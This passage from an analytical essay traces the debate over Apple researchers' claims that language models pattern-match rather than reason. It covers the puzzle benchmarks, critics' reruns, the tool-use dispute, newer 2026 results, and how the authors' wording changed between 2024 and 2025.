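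When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can shuttle back and forth and bring the others over one pair at a time. As the researchers note, the bigger boat makes the puzzle easier. The hardest case was five pairs and a three-person boat, which has very few valid solutions. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for three pairs, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models collapsed at three pairs.

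Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines the next move, while in a tightly constrained River Crossing puzzle the solver has to search among moves that look equally good. Shojaee and colleagues suggested instead that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen too few of them. Chan pointed out that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under the names "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands".

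Chan also found that the models did much better when the prompt used those familiar names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their chain of thought had not reached it, which suggests that they had memorized a solution. He gives no figures, but this was in effect a perturbation test, and the models failed it. Although Chan is a critic of the paper, his finding may be the best evidence for pattern matching to come out of the dispute.

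### Tools

Tool use means letting a model run code or call other software instead of working out every step in text. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. Listing all 32,767 moves would have exceeded the models' limits.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools raise scores and make AI systems more helpful but do not improve their reasoning. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data already, so writing one proves little. They compare this to a mathematics exam that tests whether a student understands integration. The teacher already knows the answer, so letting the student use software that integrates would defeat the purpose. They also cite the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that a system can use tools effectively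 without understanding the problem.

The exam comparison is a fair defense of the experiment. The Chinese room is a weaker one, because solving the puzzles is very close to following a rule book by hand. If following rules without understanding doesn't count as reasoning, producing a perfect list of 1,023 moves wouldn't count either.

Chan thinks the whole system should be judged, since chatbots already come with a code interpreter. He counts noticing that a program would do the job better, and then writing it, as part of the intelligence that matters. He admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a script too. But Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that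 reasoning.

Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing with and without tools. Working only in text, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some runs called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it found another that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool and puzzle, but it ran a faulty plan and didn't detect that the result was invalid. The difference must therefore have come from how the models used the tool. However, the evidence is only a handful of recorded sessions on a puzzle with an easy repeating solution.

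In a later experiment with more trials, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, which it calls Sol and Opus, on problems that require more and more successive steps. Without tools, each got 3 of 100 right at a depth of 127. At 255, Sol got one right and Opus none. With tools, accuracy on deep problems was 44 out of 50.

Shojaee and colleagues asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it cannot carry out a sequence of steps reliably. These results show that, at least for code of this difficulty, models that almost always failed at the steps could write programs that carried them out. But Shojaee and colleagues can still say that the computer did the part they wanted to test.

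### The forecast in 2026

The dispute over long procedures has continued with newer models. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He did not say what the quirk was, but it could be the one Chan suggested, that training had taught models to avoid long work by hand. Bubeck cited no rerun of the puzzles and said it would be interesting to revisit them. Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

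The reruns so far don't settle it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes collapse on Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution. Both models are older than GPT-5.5, so their results can't test Bubeck's statement. Sol may be a better test. The name matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came after GPT-5.5. If that is the model, a newer system still collapsed on long procedures without tools. But the problems were different from Apple's, and Bubeck may have meant a narrower fault.

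Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the Apple study found a real limit on how many steps a model's training allows it to follow. Newer models can follow more steps, but he thinks they mostly do so by learning from more examples and better reward signals, without learning the algorithm. He places what they do between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. If so, a longer chain of thought can raise accuracy without being a record of reasoning.

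New mathematics is a harder test for the 2024 forecast. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Bubeck, the model did this in its chain of thought, without proof-checking software. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao had also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. The unit distance proof and the improved solutions could not have been in the training data, though the rediscovered solutions could have been.

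These results rule out the crudest version of pattern matching, in which a model finds a stored answer and adapts it. They don't rule out Kambhampati's version, because a model could still build a new proof by combining kinds of steps it has seen before. But human mathematicians also reuse familiar steps, and at this level it is hard to say what a "better reasoner" would do differently. The OpenAI model's work counts as reasoning under the revised 2024 paper's definition, which depends on reaching a novel goal. A single proof can't test whether the model's answers would stay correct if the problems were reworded.

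The proof doesn't show that scale was responsible, either. Between 2024 and 2026, developers made models bigger, but they also changed the training methods and allowed longer chains of thought.

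## Whether the position changed between 2024 and 2025

Farajtabar made every statement after the October 2024 thread jointly with others, so a difference between authors can easily look like a change of mind. The comparison is clearer when it separates three questions: whether models reason, whether current methods can make them reason, and how sure the speaker is.

| Statement | Do models reason? | Can current methods get there? | How sure? |
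|---|---|---|---|
| Thread, October 2024 | "No evidence of formal reasoning"; pattern matching is the better explanation | More scale gives better pattern-matchers, not necessarily better reasoners | Firm on the finding, less so on the forecast |
| First paper, preprint, October 2024 | Perhaps not: models copy steps from their training data | Worked examples and fine-tuning will not easily help | A hypothesis |
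| First paper as published, 2025 | The same, but with a definition of reasoning based on novelty | The same | The same |
| Second paper, June 2025 | Not in a way that generalizes past a certain puzzle size | Current approaches may face fundamental barriers | Firm on the failures, guarded on the barriers |
| Second paper, November 2025 | The same, over a smaller range of puzzles | The same, and tools do not improve reasoning | Firmer on tools |
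| Talk abstract, December 2025 | Current systems "largely lack" the abilities that true reasoning involves | No forecast | Firm |

### From the thread to the ICLR version

Taken literally, Farajtabar's phrase "no evidence of formal reasoning" means only that no evidence was found, which leaves open whether models reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues made a stronger claim with less confidence in their preprint of the same month. They "hypothesize" that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", and conclude that the models' reasoning "may resemble sophisticated pattern matching more than true logical reasoning". Because the group was already more guarded than Farajtabar in October 2024, a more careful tone in the 2025 paper does not show that the position changed. It is fairer to compare the 2025 paper with the 2024 preprint than with Farajtabar's statement.

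For the version published at ICLR, Mirzadeh and colleagues made only small changes to the abstract. They changed "all models" to "models" in the claim that performance fell when only the numbers changed, a correction because Llama3-8b had not done worse. They still write in the introduction that all models did worse on the new questions. They also dropped the word "formal" from the abstract's opening sentence but kept it in the body, where they still present their findings as support for the hypothesis that models cannot do formal mathematical reasoning. They left the sentence about genuine logical reasoning unchanged. In a later text, they changed "may resemble" in the conclusion to "may be more akin to", which means the same thing.

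The more important change is the definition of reasoning by its "novel" goal, which the preprint did not have. Mirzadeh and colleagues connect this definition to length generalization, the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs, and to splitting a problem into parts and combining the results. The puzzles in the second paper test something very close to length generalization, so the group was already moving away from tests that change names and numbers before that paper appeared.

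The published version also cites Marcus's 2001 book, which the preprint did not cite. The group cites it again in the second paper, where they call for research into how well models manipulate symbols. This suggests some interest in Marcus's ideas.

In the preprint's conclusion, Mirzadeh and colleagues also expected the models' limitations to be "more pronounced" on harder mathematical tests, because grade-school problems need only basic arithmetic. The second paper used puzzles to test the effect of difficulty, and the results were less simple than that forecast.

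### The two versions of the second paper

Shojaee and colleagues grant that large reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium puzzles, which Farajtabar had not conceded in the thread. They also looked at where correct solutions appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On medium puzzles, the model tended to try wrong solutions first and find right ones later, and with four to seven disks in the Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy rose slightly as the chain of thought went on. This looks like useful searching, but the concession is about performance. A better pattern matcher would also solve more puzzles, so Farajtabar could accept the result without giving up the forecast in the thread.

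The best-known change of wording is weak evidence that anyone's opinion changed. On Apple's page for the paper by Shojaee and colleagues, the abstract ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The revised paper's abstract omits "crucial" and "true", but both words were already missing from the abstract on the preprint server arXiv by mid-June 2025, when the version of 7 June was the only one. The omission was therefore not a retreat after months of criticism. Apple's page still had the longer wording in September 2026.

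The likely reason is the server's 1,920-character limit for abstracts. The short abstract has about 1,910 characters, and Apple's is over the limit. The short version also omits "surprisingly", "ultimately" and "frontier", which here means the most advanced models. Removing "frontier" broadens the claim to large reasoning models in general. Someone trimming for length is more likely to make that cut than someone trying to claim less.

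The other change, from accuracy "collapsing to zero" in June to "near-zero" in November, is also slight. The November wording allows for an occasional success, but the text from before the November reply had already used both terms for the same Tower of Hanoi results, "zero" in a paragraph and "near-zero" in a caption.

The authors withdrew the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the impossible river crossings, which reduced their evidence, but they kept their conclusion. In both versions they suggest that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is broader than Farajtabar's forecast in the 2024 thread, which was about scale, because "current approaches" also includes the reinforcement learning that produced large reasoning models. The confidence is about the same, since "may" hedges this claim much as "not necessarily" hedged the forecast.

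The authors take a firmer position in the reply added in November. They describe the failure to follow a supplied algorithm as "a more fundamental failure mode" rather than a peculiarity of one puzzle, and they separate tool use from "genuine understanding". Mirzadeh and colleagues had already asked in the 2024 preprint whether models "really understand" mathematical concepts, but the argument that software cannot supply that understanding was new. The authors do allow that tools become valuable when nobody knows the program that solves a problem and the model has to reason its way to one. By that standard, a model would get credit for writing a new algorithm but not for reproducing the Tower of Hanoi program.

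They also acknowledge that they had access to most of the models only through the developers' online interfaces and so could say little about what happened inside them. With only those models' text to study, they could show where the models failed but had to infer why.

### The December 2025 talk

In the abstract of their NeurIPS talk, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar ask what it means for a model to reason and how to measure it. They write that popular tests such as GSM8K suggest steady progress, but controlled studies show that models can fail dramatically after small changes, such as different numbers or an irrelevant detail. Large reasoning models have raised new hopes but also shown clear limits. These models often do worse than ordinary models on simple tasks, improve "briefly" on medium ones, and collapse on harder ones despite having computing power left.

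Mirzadeh and Farajtabar distinguish reasoning from knowledge recall, tool use and agent-like behavior. They say true reasoning involves solving new problems, breaking them into steps, generalizing to new contexts, recombining partial results and coming up with new hypotheses. They think current systems largely lack these abilities. They warn that test scores may give a misleading sense of progress, because today's tests look at final answers and often use contaminated questions. They promise a critical review of the subject that examines how models solve problems as well as what they answer.

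The word "true" reappears six months after it was dropped from the second paper's short abstract, but "pattern matching" and "formal" do not appear. The concession about medium difficulty remains, though "briefly" narrows it. The claim about small changes overstates the 2024 results, at least for changes to numbers, because the dramatic drops came from adding irrelevant statements.

The exclusion of agents is new. According to Quanta Magazine, systems of AI agents have transformed software engineering since the fall of 2025, so Mirzadeh and Farajtabar were excluding the kind of system that was giving developers much of their practical success. One reason to exclude them is that, as Kambhampati told the magazine, such systems work partly because ordinary software guides the models and checks what they produce, so a system's success doesn't show how much of the work the model did. But anyone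 who excludes agents is judging only a component, and should be careful about drawing conclusions from it about what AI systems can do.

### The record in 2026

No statement by Farajtabar on the question in 2026 has come to light. Apple did not make its researchers available when Quanta Magazine asked to interview them for its July essay, so nobody from the group answered Bubeck's criticism there. The magazine gives no reason. Companies often keep researchers from speaking to journalists, so their absence is no evidence that Farajtabar had changed his mind or lost interest. The old abstract on Apple's page is equally weak evidence that he had not, because few people edit the web page of a finished paper.

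In May 2026, five months after the talk, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem. Solving new problems was the first ability listed in the December abstract, but Farajtabar has not said publicly whether he thinks the result demonstrates that ability.

### How much the edits show about one author

A last author can normally object to a sentence in a joint paper, so Farajtabar presumably accepted the published wording, though he may not have chosen it. Parshin Shojaee submitted the June paper to the preprint server and may have trimmed its abstract without the other authors. The first author usually does most of the drafting, and this was Mirzadeh on one paper and Shojaee on the other, so a change of tone between the papers could simply reflect a change of writer. The new definition in the ICLR version could be a response to reviewers.

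The talk abstract is better evidence because it has only two authors, but Mirzadeh's name comes first, and the verdict matches what Mirzadeh had told Marcus in June. The two must also have written it some time before the talk, possibly before the November revision was finished, so it can't show what Farajtabar thought after answering the critics.

### Softer, sharper or a different claim

The evidence that the position softened is weak once cuts made for length are set aside. The remaining evidence is the correction to "all models", the smaller range of puzzles and the admission that reasoning models do better at medium difficulty. All three are concessions about results rather than about whether the models reason, and in December Mirzadeh and Farajtabar were still saying that they mostly did not.

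There is a stronger case that the position sharpened. The group extended its doubts to newer models and training methods, and ruled out tools, and later agents, as evidence of reasoning. But these exclusions make the claim harder to refute without adding evidence for it. The group's language also stayed tentative on whether current methods can succeed, the question where confidence matters most.

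The third possibility, that the claim moved from what models are to where they fail, fits the second paper well. In 2024 pattern matching was the proposed explanation for the models' behavior in general. In 2025 the authors mention it only briefly, and most of the paper is about the puzzle size at which accuracy collapses. A claim about where models fail is easier to test and overturn, since newer models can be given the same puzzles. But the talk abstract doesn't fit this reading, because in it Mirzadeh and Farajtabar return to what current systems are missing.

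The joint verdict stayed the same, but the standard for reasoning changed. In October 2024, a model fell short of formal reasoning if a new name or an irrelevant remark changed its answer, and the comparison was with a grade-school student who understood the mathematics. By December 2025, true reasoning also included generating new hypotheses. Both a model and the student could pass the earlier test and fail the later one.
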